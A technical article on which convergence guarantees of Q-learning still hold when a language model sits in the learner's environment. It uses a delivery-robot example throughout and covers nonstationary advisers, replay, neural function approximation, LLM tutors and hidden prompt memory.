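# Treating a Language Model as Part of a Reinforcement Learner's Environment: Which Convergence Guarantees Survive

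## What Q-learning's convergence proof assumes about the environment

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the learner, improves its choices by trial and error. At each step it observes a situation, picks an action and receives a numerical reward. It aims to collect as much reward as possible over time. Much of the basic theory concerns a single learner in a world whose rules never change. The best-known results of this theory are convergence theorems, proofs that the learner's estimates approach the correct ones with enough experience.

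Engineers now often train such a learner beside a large language model (LLM), a neural network trained to continue text. The LLM may suggest actions, set subgoals, score progress, compete in the same market or simulate the learner's world. The standard textbook by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, in its chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, defines the environment as everything the agent cannot change arbitrarily, including a robot's own motors. By that rule, an LLM outside the learner's control is part of the environment. However, the convergence theorems cover only environments with fixed probabilities, and the responses of an LLM that remembers, receives updates or learns may not have fixed probabilities.

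### The learner and its update

The usual model of an environment is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states $s$, a set of actions $a$, a transition kernel $P(s'|s,a)$ giving the probability of each next state, and an average reward $r(s,a)$. The next state and reward depend only on the current state and action, not on how the learner got there. The probabilities are also stationary, meaning they do not change over time. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017) describes this as the key assumption in the definition. A discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less.

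The running example is a delivery robot that is either outside or inside a building. Outside, it can sort parcels, which gives a reward of 2 and leaves it outside, or try the door, which gives no reward and gets it inside with probability 0.3. Inside, every action delivers a parcel for a reward of 10 and returns the robot outside. The discount factor is $\gamma = 0.5$.

Q-learning keeps a table with one number $Q(s,a)$ for each state and action, an estimate of the total discounted reward from taking $a$ in $s$ and acting as well as possible afterwards. The correct numbers, $Q^*$, satisfy the Bellman equation:

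$$Q^*(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s'|s,a)\,\max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')$$

For the robot, the solution is 4 for sorting, 3.2 for trying the door and 12 for being inside, so the best policy is to sort parcels forever. The learner does not know $P$ and cannot solve the equation directly. After each step it moves one table entry a fraction $\alpha$, the step size, towards what it has just experienced:

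$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\,\big]$$

Suppose the entry for trying the door is 2, the entries for being inside are 12, and $\alpha = 0.1$. The robot tries the door and gets in. The bracketed term, called the target, is $0 + 0.5 \times 12 = 6$, so the entry for trying the door rises to $0.9 \times 2 + 0.1 \times 6 = 2.4$.

### The theorem and its proof

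Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved that these updates bring every entry to $Q^*$ with probability 1 under the following conditions:

- The states and actions are finite in number, and the learner stores its estimates in a look-up table.
- The transition kernel and the average rewards are fixed, and the rewards are bounded.
- The learner tries every action in every state infinitely often.
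- For each state-action pair, the step sizes add up to infinity while their squares add up to a finite number.

Step sizes of $1, \tfrac12, \tfrac13, \dots$ meet the last condition. Their sum grows without limit, so the estimate can move any distance from a bad starting value, and their squares sum to about 1.64, so the accumulated noise dies away. A constant step size of 0.1 does not meet the condition, and the estimates keep fluctuating. The conditions allow any behaviour policy, the rule that chooses actions while the data come in, as long as it keeps trying every action. Q-learning is off-policy in this sense.

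The proof has two parts. The first concerns the Bellman operator $T$, which takes a table $Q$ and uses it to compute the right-hand side of the Bellman equation. If two tables differ by at most $d$ in any entry, they differ by at most $\gamma d$ after one application of $T$, because the rewards cancel, the maxima differ by at most $d$, averaging over next states cannot widen the gap, and the discount shrinks it. $T$ is therefore a contraction, and applying it repeatedly brings any table closer to $Q^*$, the only table that $T$ leaves unchanged. With $\gamma = 0.5$, a maximum error of 8 falls to at most 4, then 2, then 1.

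The second part deals with noise. The learner cannot apply $T$, but its targets equal the output of $T$ on average. If the table already holds the robot's correct values, trying the door yields a target of 6 when the door opens and 2 when it does not, and $0.3 \times 6 + 0.7 \times 2 = 3.2$, the correct entry. Jaakkola, Jordan and Singh, in *Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Dynamic Programming Algorithms*, turn this into a short proof. They write the error as $\Delta_t = Q_t - Q^*$ and the update as

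$$\Delta_{t+1} = (1-\alpha_t)\,\Delta_t + \alpha_t F_t,$$

where $F_t$ is the target minus $Q^*$. Given everything that has happened so far, the expected size of $F_t$ is at most $\gamma$ times the largest current error, and its variance grows no faster than the square of that error. The pull inwards wins and the noise averages out, around one target that stays put.

Watkins and Dayan's own proof also depends on a fixed kernel. They imagine writing each experience on a card and stacking the cards in a deck. To simulate an action, one searches down from the top for a card with the same state and action, tosses a biased coin to decide whether to accept it, and keeps searching until a card is accepted. The accepted card gives the next state. The learner's table holds exactly the optimal values for this card game. As the deck grows, the game's probabilities approach those of the real environment,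 so the table approaches $Q^*$. But the deck holds cards from the learner's whole history, so if the environment changed during that time, the deck mixes samples from several environments and the game's probabilities may not approach those of any single one.

### Absorbing a second component

Now put an intercom on the robot's door and let an LLM answer it. The LLM either buzzes the door, in which case trying it succeeds with probability 0.9, or ignores the call, in which case it succeeds with probability 0.1. Write $b$ for the LLM's choice and $\mu(b|s)$ for the probability of that choice in state $s$. The learner never has to know about $b$. It faces the kernel

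$$P_\mu(s'|s,a) = \sum_b \mu(b|s)\,P(s'|s,a,b),$$

with the reward averaged over $b$ in the same way. An LLM that buzzes a quarter of the time gives $0.25 \times 0.9 + 0.75 \times 0.1 = 0.3$, which is the original door again.

*Best Possible Q-Learning* (Jiang and Lu, 2023) gives the same sum for a team of learners, with the teammates' joint policy in place of $\mu$. The result is what *MAT-Agent* (2025) calls the induced MDP, the problem one agent faces while the others keep their policies fixed. It is an ordinary MDP, so the convergence theorem applies in full. The theorem still holds if the LLM samples its answers, because the sum averages over them. It also holds if the LLM reacts to the learner's action, because $\mu(b|s,a)$ can replace $\mu(b|s)$ in the sum. In both cases, the probabilities of the LLM's answers must depend only on the current state and action and stay fixed over time.

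The induced MDP does depend on $\mu$, and so does the best policy in it:

| Chance that the LLM buzzes | Chance that the door opens | Value of trying the door | Value of sorting | Better action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.3 | 3.20 | 4.00 | sort |
| 0.50 | 0.5 | 4.00 | 4.00 | either |
| 0.75 | 0.7 | 5.19 | 4.59 | try the door |

### Where the proof breaks

Now suppose the LLM's policy varies, and let $\mu_t$ be its policy at step $t$. The policy can vary because someone changes the model, or because the model's output depends on something missing from the learner's state, such as a transcript of earlier calls. In both cases the learner's kernel changes from one step to the next, and so does its Bellman operator $T_t$.

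Each $T_t$ is still a contraction. The step that fails is the bound on the expected size of $F_t$. It relied on $Q^*$ being the table that the operator leaves unchanged, and in general no single table has that property for all the operators at once. The best available bound is

$$\|T_t Q - Q^*\| \le \gamma\,\|Q - Q^*\| + \|T_t Q^* - Q^*\|,$$

where the bars denote the largest difference in any entry. The extra term on the right does not shrink as the learner gains experience. Suppose the robot has learned the correct values for an LLM that buzzes a quarter of the time, and the LLM switches to three quarters. The average target for trying the door jumps from 3.2 to $0.7 \times 6 + 0.3 \times 2 = 4.8$, and further updates move the learner away from a table that was right a moment before. If the changes in $\mu_t$ are small the extra term is small too, and one can hope to bound the error instead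 of removing it.

The step sizes add to the problem. If the learner uses $1/n$, its thousandth try of the door moves the entry by only a thousandth of the difference. This schedule removes noise in a fixed environment, but it also makes the learner slow to adjust when the environment changes.

Research on several learners in one environment identified this problem long ago. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019), an overview of the theory, notes that learners that ignore each other's learning may fail to converge outside a few special settings, though they sometimes perform well enough in practice. When the proof does not apply, convergence is no longer guaranteed, but a particular system may still work.

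### Settling, being right and acting well

"Convergence" can mean three different things: the estimates stop changing, they settle on the correct values for the process the learner actually faces, or the resulting policy earns close to the most reward available. In a fixed, finite MDP, the theorem guarantees all three, which is probably why people often confuse them. In other environments, some can hold without the others.

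Q-learning's estimates can converge even without a fixed transition kernel. In *Q-Learning for Stochastic Control under General Information Structures and Non-Markovian Environments*, Kara and Yüksel (2024) prove that Q-learning with $1/n$ step sizes converges if the long-run average reward and next-state frequencies for each state-action pair approach limits. The limiting Q-values solve the Bellman equation defined by those averages. Kara and Yüksel analyze what these values mean separately for each type of environment.

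Suppose the LLM operating the intercom remembers the last call and alternates, buzzing with probability 0.75 on one try of the door and 0.25 on the next. The door opens half of the time in the long run, so the theorem applies, and the robot's estimates settle at 4 for both actions. These estimates are wrong about the process, because the door never has an even chance of opening on any actual try. A robot that could tell which kind of try came next would do better by trying the door when the probability was 0.75 and then sorting parcels, a plan worth 4.8 at the start.

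If the LLM keeps each policy for a block of tries, and each block is twice as long as the last, even the averages fail to converge. The running frequency with which the door opens swings forever between about 0.43 and 0.57, a range that includes the point of indifference, 0.5. The estimated value of trying the door cannot converge either.

Wrong values can also produce the right policy, since only their order matters. When the LLM buzzes three quarters of the time, trying the door is worth 0.59 more than sorting, so errors of up to 0.29 in each estimate leave the choice unchanged. A policy that is optimal in the induced MDP is optimal only given $\mu$. When the LLM rarely buzzes, the robot's best choice is to sort parcels for a value of 4, but trying the door would be worth 6.2 if the LLM always buzzed. The robot can't achieve that improvement through its own learning, because the LLM's policy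 would have to change.

### Why experience replay is harmless in a fixed world

Many learners store each transition, the record $(s, a, r, s')$, in a buffer and train repeatedly on samples from it, a technique called experience replay. Q-learning can use transitions collected under old and worse policies because it requires only that $s'$ be a fair draw from $P(\cdot|s,a)$, regardless of which policy chose $a$. While the kernel $P$ is fixed, a transition from early in training is as valid a sample as a recent one.

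Watkins and Dayan already mention a subtler problem. A learner that endlessly replays a finite buffer will find the best policy for that sample of the world. If the robot has tried the door ten times and got in five times, it will learn from pure replay that the door opens half of the time, even if the true rate is different.

Szlak and Shamir (2021), in *Convergence Results For Q-Learning With Experience Replay*, show that collecting fresh data solves this problem. In their algorithm, the learner makes $M$ updates from a uniformly sampled buffer after every $K$ real steps. The main difficulty in the proof is that the noise in a replayed update does not average to zero, because its mean depends on what is in the buffer. The estimates still converge to $Q^*$, provided the learner keeps visiting every state-action pair at a sufficient rate. However, replay slows the guaranteed convergence.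 The bound on the number of updates grows as a coverage constant $c$ shrinks, and $c$ can be at most $K/(M+K)$, so with three replayed updates per real step it is at most a quarter. Szlak and Shamir also prove that, in a class of MDPs where the crucial transitions are rare, replay finds the optimal values before ordinary Q-learning does.

Q-learning's convergence proof assumes that the transition kernel is fixed. When another component changes its policy, the kernel changes, and old transitions are samples from the previous kernel.

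### Neural networks in place of tables

Most practical learners estimate $Q(s,a)$ with a function that has adjustable weights instead of a table, so experience in one state also changes the estimates in others. This lets them handle states they have never seen, but it removes one of the theorem's conditions, and Watkins and Dayan warned that Q-learning may not converge correctly without the table. This problem can occur even in a fixed environment that contains no LLM.

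Even for linear functions, the simplest case, applying $T$ usually gives a function that is no longer linear, and forcing the result back into the linear class can undo the contraction. *Non-Asymptotic Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Algorithms* (2026) describes linear Q-learning as unstable in general. *Linear $Q$-Learning Does Not Diverge in $L^2$* (Liu, Xie and Zhang, 2025) studies a behaviour policy that mixes random actions with a smoothed preference for high estimates and limits how sharp that preference can become. It proves that, under this policy, the expected squared size of the weights shrinks at a known rate to a bounded set. The result does not show that the weights stop moving or end up near the right values. For tabular Q-learning with a similar policy, the same paper proves convergence to $Q^*$.

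There are several positive results for neural networks, each with conditions. *Bridging Neural Tangent Kernel Analysis and Reinforcement Learning for Deep Function Approximation* (2026) summarises a 2020 proof by Xu and Gu that, if the network is wide enough, deep Q-learning finds the optimal policy with an error that falls as $1/\sqrt{T}$ after $T$ steps. Liu and colleagues point out that the proof also makes a strong assumption about the behaviour policy, which in practice has to be close to optimal already. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a 2023 result by Zhang and colleagues for the deep Q-network (DQN), the standard combination of Q-learning, a neural network, a replay buffer and a slowly updated copy of the network that computes the targets. DQN's estimates approach the true values as the buffer grows, provided that the network can represent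 those values exactly.

The most detailed recent bound comes from Halgryn, Meylahn and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Independence Assumption*. Earlier analyses had treated the samples in the buffer as independent, although they come from one continuous stream of experience. Halgryn and colleagues allow for the dependence and bound how far the learned policy falls short of the optimal one. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the bound is

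$$\frac{\phi}{(1-\gamma)^2}\, n^{-\frac{s}{2(s+d)}} + \frac{\gamma^{K+1}}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of samples in each round of fitting, $K$ is the number of rounds, $s$ is the smoothness of the function to be learned, and $d$ is that function's effective dimension. The factor $\phi$ measures the mismatch between the data and the situations that the learned policies lead to. With $s = 2$ and $d = 4$, halving the first term takes 64 times as much data, compared with 16 times if the samples were independent.

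This result concerns the quality of the policy, which users care about most. But it assumes that $\phi$ is finite, that applying $T$ to any function the network can represent gives another function of the same well-behaved kind, and that the data come from a fixed behaviour policy. A real DQN changes its behaviour policy as it learns, and Halgryn and colleagues describe extending the result to that case as an open problem.

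*On the Convergence of Semi-Gradient TD* (2026) analyses learning towards a moving target in an idealised two-layer network of unlimited width that learns in continuous time. Learning converges exponentially to a single equilibrium if the network approaches its current target faster than its own changes shift that target. The argument extends to a version of Q-learning with added randomness in the policy. The paper gives no guarantee for networks of finite width or for training on random samples.

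Roughly speaking, as of late 2026, neural Q-learning provably works in a fixed environment if the network is expressive enough, the data cover enough states and actions, and a further condition holds that engineers usually cannot check in advance. No general proof shows that an ordinary DQN's estimates converge on an ordinary problem, let alone to $Q^*$. If such a learner becomes unstable in an environment that includes an LLM, the LLM may therefore not be the cause. A control run with the LLM's policy held fixed would help determine whether it is.

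### Text as the state

The condition that the number of states be finite fits poorly with an LLM, which communicates in text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (the units into which an LLM divides text), there are about $10^{94}$ possible 20-token messages. That number is finite, but no learner will encounter every message even once. If the state is the whole transcript so far and the transcript can grow without limit, the number of states is infinite. No state ever recurs either, because each new message makes the transcript longer, so the learner cannot try every action in every state infinitely often, as the proof requires.

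Ayesta, Foss and colleagues (2025), in *On the instability of local learning algorithms*, prove that Q-learning with a table can fail outright, rather than just learn slowly, when there are infinitely many states. Their examples are pairs of queues, where the state is the number of jobs waiting in each. In one example, a dispatcher chooses between two rules for sending new jobs to the queues. Always using one rule keeps the queues short, while the other lets them grow. A Q-learner with poor initial values or an unsuitable exploration rate may never find the good rule. When it reaches a state for the first time, it has only its initial values to guide it. If these lead to choices that lengthen the queues, it moves on to more new states. What it learned in earlier states doesn't help it there, and with positive probability it never returns to them.

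As the discount factor approaches 1, the learner's cost grows without limit, while the cost of the good rule stays bounded. The proof covers a constant step size and a cost that depends only on the change in the queues. In simulations of 1,000 runs of 10,000 steps each, Ayesta and colleagues found practically the same growth with decreasing step sizes and with a cost based on the total number of jobs. In a second example, a server can give priority to either of two queues. Always giving priority to the same queue keeps the system stable, whichever queue it is, but the mixture that exploration produces makes it unstable.

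The theorem is about queues, and nobody seems to have proved a similar one for text. But the same mechanism applies to dialogue, where a learner that always reaches new states has only its initial values to act on. Whether this does damage depends on where those values lead the learner, and restarting the dialogue every few turns limits how far it can stray.

The natural remedy is to sort texts into a finite number of categories and show the learner only the category. This restores the finite table, but two messages in the same category may lead to different futures, so the categories need not form an MDP even when the LLM is frozen. Kara and Yüksel's theorem still applies if the long-run averages converge. For continuous states divided into cells, they also show that the resulting policy is close to optimal if nearby states have similar consequences. With text, someone has to define "nearby",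 and similar wording may not be enough, because changing one word from "buzz" to "ignore" can alter everything that happens next.

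## A language model that only suggests actions

The LLM on the intercom controlled the door. Now suppose that the LLM only recommends whether the robot should sort parcels or try the door, and the robot can follow or ignore the recommendation. The door opens with probability 0.3 whatever the LLM recommends, and the rewards stay the same. The LLM can influence which transitions the robot collects, but not the transition kernel or the reward. Tabular Q-learning converges to the same limit however often the LLM changes, as long as the robot keeps trying every action in every state.

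### Why the adviser may change

The Q-learning update does not use the probability with which the robot chose its action, and its target takes the maximum over all next actions, regardless of which one the robot takes. Advice therefore affects which table entry the robot updates, but not the average change that update makes.

Regehr and Ayoub (2021), in *An Elementary Proof that Q-learning Converges Almost Surely*, make the requirement explicit. Given the entire history, the next state must follow the transition kernel:

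$$\Pr(s_{t+1}=s' \mid s_0,a_0,\dots,s_t,a_t) = P(s' \mid s_t,a_t)$$

The action $a_t$ can depend on the history in any way. For example, the LLM may keep a transcript, be updated halfway through training, or adapt its advice to the robot's mistakes. *A Discrete-Time Switching System Analysis of Q-learning* (2021) notes that the order of visits may even be arbitrary rather than generated by a random rule.

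The equation does rule out an adviser with private information about what will happen next. Suppose a guard is at the desk a third of the time, independently at each step, and the door opens with probability 0.7 when the guard is there and 0.1 otherwise, so the average is still 0.3. The LLM can see the desk through a camera but the robot can't, and the robot tries the door only when the LLM sees the guard. The robot then learns values of 5.19 for the door and 4.59 for sorting, which would be correct if the door opened with probability 0.7 at every step. If the engineers later switch the LLM off, the robot will try the door at every opportunity, which is worth 2.61, when it could get 4 from sorting.

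The robot must also record the action it actually executes. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, study learners whose chosen actions another component may override. They prove that Q-learning still converges to the original environment's $Q^*$ if it records the executed action and visits every state-action pair infinitely often, even if the override rule depends on the learner's whole policy. If the robot instead records the action it chose, the LLM's overrides become part of the transition kernel, and the convergence theorem applies only if the override rule stays fixed.

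### Bad advice and missing data

Suppose the LLM always recommends the door, which is the worse action. The robot follows it on 90% of its decisions outside and picks at random on the other 10%, so it sorts parcels only 5% of the time. It needs about 2,000 decisions to collect 100 tries of sorting, compared with 200 if it always picked at random. The estimates still converge to 4 for sorting and 3.2 for the door. The advice costs time and reward, as in the regret bounds of Zhan, Bou Ammar and Taylor (2016), in *Theoretically-Grounded Policy Advice from Multiple Teachers in Reinforcement Learning Settings*, where good teachers help and bad teachers hurt. (Regret is the reward a learner loses compared with acting optimally throughout.)

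If the robot always follows the same advice, it never sorts, and the entry for sorting keeps its starting value. If the entries start at 0, the one for the door converges to 2.61, the value of trying the door forever. The robot will prefer the door even after the advice stops, unless it explores. If the entry for sorting starts at 10, the entry for the door converges to 5.75, because the target includes the untested 10. The estimates converge in both cases, but the limit depends on an arbitrary starting value.

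*Online Transfer Learning in Reinforcement Learning Domains* (Zhan and Taylor, 2015) proves that a finite amount of advice cannot change the limit of tabular Q-learning, provided the usual conditions hold. It adds that unlimited advice does not change the limit either if the learner still visits every state-action pair infinitely often.

Exploration can become rarer over time, but not too quickly. If the robot ignores the advice with probability $1/n$ on its $n$th decision outside, independently each time, it does so infinitely often. With probability $1/n^2$, it does so only about 1.64 times on average, and coverage fails. Even with probability $1/n$, the deviations may come too late to correct the estimate if step sizes shrink as $1/t$ with the total number of steps $t$, because the step sizes at those deviations add up to a finite number. Langlois and Everitt's algorithm avoids this by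 counting visits to each state-action pair separately.

It also matters which component chooses the final action. A robot that picks a random action 10% of the time doesn't explore if the LLM replaces that action before the robot executes it. Langlois and Everitt therefore warn that standard random exploration no longer guarantees coverage when another component can modify actions.

### On-policy learners and neural networks

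On-policy methods need data from the policy they are learning, so the argument above doesn't cover them. Sarsa, the closest on-policy relative of Q-learning, replaces the maximum in the target with the value of the next action the learner actually takes. Suppose the LLM makes the robot try the door on half of its decisions outside, forever, and the robot otherwise chooses the action with the higher estimate. Sarsa's estimates settle at 3.63 for sorting and 2.88 for the door, because they include the reward lost to future interference. A different adviser would produce different numbers. Langlois and Everitt show that for some override rules, the equations that define Sarsa's limit have no solution. Sarsa converges to $Q^*$ if it draws the next action in its target from its own policy and that policy gradually becomes greedy, always picking the action with the highest estimate.

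Proximal policy optimization (PPO) and advantage actor-critic (A2C) are on-policy methods that adjust the probabilities of actions directly. In the simplest method of this kind, the robot has a preference $\theta$ for the door and changes it in proportion to the reward times the derivative of $\log \pi(a)$, where $\pi(a)$ is the probability of the action taken. If $\pi(\text{door}) = 0.1$, that derivative is 0.9 for the door and $-0.1$ for sorting. Suppose both actions earn a reward of 1. When the robot chooses for itself, the average change is proportional to $0.1 \times 0.9 - 0.9 \times 0.1 = 0$. If the LLM chooses the door every time, the average change is proportional to 0.9, and the robot comes to prefer the door even though it earns no more than sorting. PPO and A2C subtract an estimate of the expected reward, which removes this particular bias only if the estimate is accurate.

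DQN, the neural version of Q-learning, is off-policy, but its value estimates share weights, so the mix of data can affect them. Suppose a robot stores a single number for two sorting tables that give rewards of 2 and 4, and ignores later rewards. If it uses both tables equally often, its estimate is 3. If the LLM's suggestions lead it to use the first table 90% of the time, the estimate falls to 2.2. Tabular Q-learning would store 2 and 4 separately, whatever the mix.

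The data can also determine whether a proof of convergence applies at all. For linear functions, Zhan and Taylor rely on an earlier theorem by Melo and colleagues that restricts the behaviour policy. With a single feature $\phi$, a number describing each state and action, the condition is

$$\mathbb{E}[\phi(s,a)^2] > \gamma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\phi(s,a_{\text{greedy}})^2],$$

where $a$ comes from the behaviour policy and $a_{\text{greedy}}$ is the action with the highest current estimate. If $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\phi$ is 2 for one action and 1 for the other in every state, the learner must take the first action at least 75% of the time, roughly, to meet the condition for all weights. An adviser that recommends the second action too often can therefore take the learner outside the theorem, although the estimates may still converge.

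### LLM tutors in three games

The main experiment on this arrangement is in Toral and Lazebnik (2025), *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Convergence using Pre-trained Large Language Models as Tutors*. They tested 54 configurations, combining three learners (DQN, PPO and A2C), three tutors (Llama 3.1, Vicuna and DeepSeek-R1) and three games (Blackjack, Snake and Connect Four), with and without reuse of stored advice. The tutors were small models, with 8 to 14 billion parameters, and received no training on the games.

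At the start of training, the learner took every action from the tutor. The probability of consulting the tutor fell steadily to 0.1 over the first 1,000 to 3,000 steps and then stayed there. Training lasted 8,000 to 15,000 steps, depending on the game. With reuse, the program stored the tutor's answer for each state and could repeat it up to three times before querying the tutor again.

Toral and Lazebnik scored each run by its average reward over the whole of training, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. A higher score can mean faster learning, a better final policy or both, so the scores don't translate into a factor by which tutoring sped up training. The published results give scores for 40 tutored configurations:

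| Game | Learner | Score without tutor | Range with tutor | Tutored configurations that beat the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackjack | DQN | 0.622 | 0.533–0.655 | 2 of 6 |
| Blackjack | PPO | 0.535 | 0.487–0.582 | 2 of 4 |
| Blackjack | A2C | 0.605 | 0.515–0.618 | 1 of 4 |
| Connect Four | DQN | 0.707 | 0.662–0.708 | 1 of 4 |
| Connect Four | PPO | 0.694 | 0.655–0.746 | 3 of 4 |
| Connect Four | A2C | 0.545 | 0.433–0.525 | 0 of 4 |
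| Snake | DQN | 0.370 | 0.377–0.602 | 6 of 6 |
| Snake | PPO | 0.556 | 0.455–0.540 | 0 of 4 |
| Snake | A2C | 0.597 | 0.479–0.584 | 0 of 4 |

Toral and Lazebnik conclude that tutoring significantly speeds up convergence. The scores clearly support this only for DQN on Snake, where the untutored learner did worst. Elsewhere, 9 of 34 tutored configurations beat the baseline. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 0.606, compared with 0.581 for the untutored learners, but its scores cover only DQN on Blackjack and Snake. On Blackjack it was slightly below the baseline. Each configuration was run three times, so many of the smaller differences could be noise.

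The results across learners roughly fit the theory. Tutoring helped DQN in 9 of 16 configurations, PPO in 5 of 12 and A2C in 1 of 12. For PPO and A2C, the program computed the learner's own probability for each action even when the tutor had chosen it, which creates the mismatch described above. But the experiment doesn't separate the effect of this mismatch from other possible causes, and without the Snake results, tutoring helped DQN in only 3 of 10 configurations.

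In the DQN set-up, Toral and Lazebnik replaced the usual random exploration with a choice between the learner's own policy and the tutor's advice. This could leave gaps in coverage, because an action that neither the policy nor the tutor favours might never occur, except when the program can't read the tutor's reply and picks an action at random. Keeping a small probability of a random action would remove this risk.

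Reusing advice raised the score in 10 of 20 comparisons and lowered it in the other 10. Toral and Lazebnik also report that it made training less stable. One possible reason is that the learner repeats a bad answer several times when a new query might have produced a better one. Zhu, Cai and colleagues, who introduced the reuse budget in *Learning by Reusing Previous Advice in Teacher-Student Paradigm* (2020), had already warned that following poor advice for too long can hurt performance. They proposed dropping advice that fails to raise the action's estimated value, or reusing advice with a shrinking probability. For tabular Q-learning, none of these rules changes the limit if coverage holds, so any instability would be temporary.

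The main practical benefit of reuse was that it cut the time spent waiting for the LLM by 5 to 596 minutes compared with tutoring without reuse, depending on the game and tutor. Training with a tutor still took considerably longer than training without one.

### Does wrong guidance cost only exploration?

An earlier proposal, LLM-guided Q-learning, has the LLM suggest values instead of actions. In *Enhancing Q-Learning with Large Language Model Heuristics*, Wu (2024) adds a heuristic term $h$ from the LLM to the learner's estimate, giving $\hat q = q + h$. Wu claims that inaccurate guidance only leads to extra exploration and that the estimates still converge to $Q^*$.

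In the offline version, the LLM supplies values for a few state-action pairs, and the learner fits its estimates to them before ordinary learning begins. If the estimates are stored in a table, this amounts to choosing their starting values, and the convergence theorem allows any. Suppose the LLM rates the door at 20, the highest value Wu's method permits in this environment, while the entries for being inside are 12. The average target for the door is then $0.3 \times 6 + 0.7 \times 10 = 8.8$, so trying the door tends to lower its entry, and the robot recovers after wasting some time on the door.

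An underestimate is more dangerous. If the LLM rates sorting at 0 and the robot always picks the action with the higher estimate, it may never sort and so never discover the mistake. Wu recognises that underrating the best action hurts performance if another action then looks better. The claim therefore holds for the offline version with a table only if the robot keeps exploring.

The online version can add guidance at any point in training, through an extra term in the loss that the learner minimises:

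$$L = (y - \hat q(s,a))^2 + (\hat q(s,a) - g)^2$$

$y$ is the usual target and $g$ is the LLM's value. If both terms apply to an entry with equal weight throughout training, the entry settles halfway between $y$ and $g$. Suppose the LLM keeps rating sorting at 0 and gives no value for the door. The robot's estimates settle at 1.65 for sorting and 2.61 for the door, even if it tries both actions forever. It then ranks the door higher, so the wrong guidance has changed the final policy as well as the exploration. Wu's convergence proof does not cover this case because it uses the ordinary Bellman operator, which has no guidance term. If the guidance eventually stops, this problem does not persist for a table with full coverage.

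Wu tested the offline version on eight control tasks, using GPT-4 and a neural learner called TD3. Guidance reduced the number of samples needed from 600,000 to 400,000 on Hopper and from 372,000 to 262,000 on Walker2d, but only from 400,000 to 399,000 on Ant. GPT-4 supplied at most four values per task, and none for three tasks. The tests show that guidance can help, but they don't test the claim about wrong guidance, because none of them used deliberately wrong guidance.

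### When advice becomes part of the state

In some systems, the learner sees the advice and learns how much to rely on it. In *Guiding Exploration in Reinforcement Learning Through LLM-Augmented Observations* (2025), a PPO learner receives the LLM's hint as an extra input, along with a signal for whether a hint is available, and learns to follow useful hints and ignore the rest.

The next hint is now part of the next state. If $h$ is the current hint and $\nu(h'|s')$ is the probability of hint $h'$ in state $s'$, the learner's kernel is

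$$P(s',h' \mid s,h,a) = P(s' \mid s,a)\,\nu(h' \mid s').$$

When the LLM changes, both $\nu$ and the kernel change, so the argument that the adviser affects only the choice of data no longer applies.

For a table, this is still harmless if the rest of the state contains everything relevant to the future. The correct values then don't depend on the hint, so the same table $Q^*$ satisfies the Bellman equation for every $\nu$. But hints are often useful because they contain information the learner can't observe. Suppose the LLM's hint now indicates whether the guard is at the desk. While the hints are accurate, the door opens with probability 0.7 after a "yes". If an update makes the hints unrelated to the guard, that probability drops to 0.3, and what the robot learned about "yes" is no longer correct.

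## A frozen language model that remembers the interaction

Freezing an LLM's weights fixes the probability of each response to a given prompt. But the prompt usually contains more than the learner's current state. It may include earlier turns, notes the LLM wrote to itself, or text that a search tool retrieved from past sessions. If the learner can't see this material, the LLM's response probabilities can differ between situations that look the same to the learner.

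Experiments with LLMs in repeated games differ in how much history they include in the prompt. In *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025), the LLM receives all previous rounds as chat messages. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) includes only the ten most recent rounds. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) compares a condition in which the opponent is fixed and the prompt includes the history of play with one in which opponents change and the prompt omits that history. The weights are the same in both conditions, but an opponent that learns would face a different environment in each.

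### Random sampling and hidden memory

The induced MDP already absorbs random sampling from fixed probabilities, but it does not absorb hidden memory. Let $m$ be everything in the prompt apart from the learner's state $s$, and let $\mu(b|s,m)$ be the probability of response $b$. After each step, a fixed rule $\varphi$ updates the memory to $m' = \varphi(m,s,a,b)$. The state and the memory together then have the kernel

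$$P(s',m'|s,m,a) = \sum_b \mu(b|s,m)\,P(s'|s,a,b)\,\mathbf{1}[m'=\varphi(m,s,a,b)],$$

where the last factor is 1 if the update rule produces $m'$ and 0 otherwise. Nothing in this formula changes over time. A learner that sees both $s$ and $m$ therefore faces an ordinary MDP, and the convergence theorem applies if the memory has finitely many possible contents.

A learner that sees only $s$ faces a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), an MDP in which part of the state is hidden. The probability of each next $s$ then depends on what the memory is likely to contain, which depends on the learner's earlier actions. If the model version changes without notice, the version can also act as a hidden part of the state.

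### A repeated prisoner's dilemma

Suppose the learner and an LLM play a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, both choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (2026) uses the same payoffs in its prompts. The discount factor is 0.9. The LLM plays tit-for-tat, cooperating in the first round and then copying the learner's previous move.

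A learner that sees its own last move knows everything relevant about the LLM's memory. If it has just cooperated, cooperating forever is worth $3/(1-0.9) = 30$. Defecting once and then returning to cooperation yields 5, then 0, then 3 in every later round, for a total of $5 + 0 + 0.81 \times 30 = 29.3$ after discounting. Defecting forever is worth $5 + 0.9 \times 10 = 14$. Q-learning correctly learns to cooperate.

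Now suppose the learner has no state, keeps only one table entry for each move, and explores by picking a random move in every round. The LLM cooperates in half of the rounds, regardless of the learner's current move, so cooperation earns 1.5 on average and defection earns 3. The estimates converge to $3/(1-0.9) = 30$ for defection and $1.5 + 0.9 \times 30 = 28.5$ for cooperation, so the learner chooses to defect. But once it defects in every round, the LLM does too, and the policy is worth only 10 from then on.

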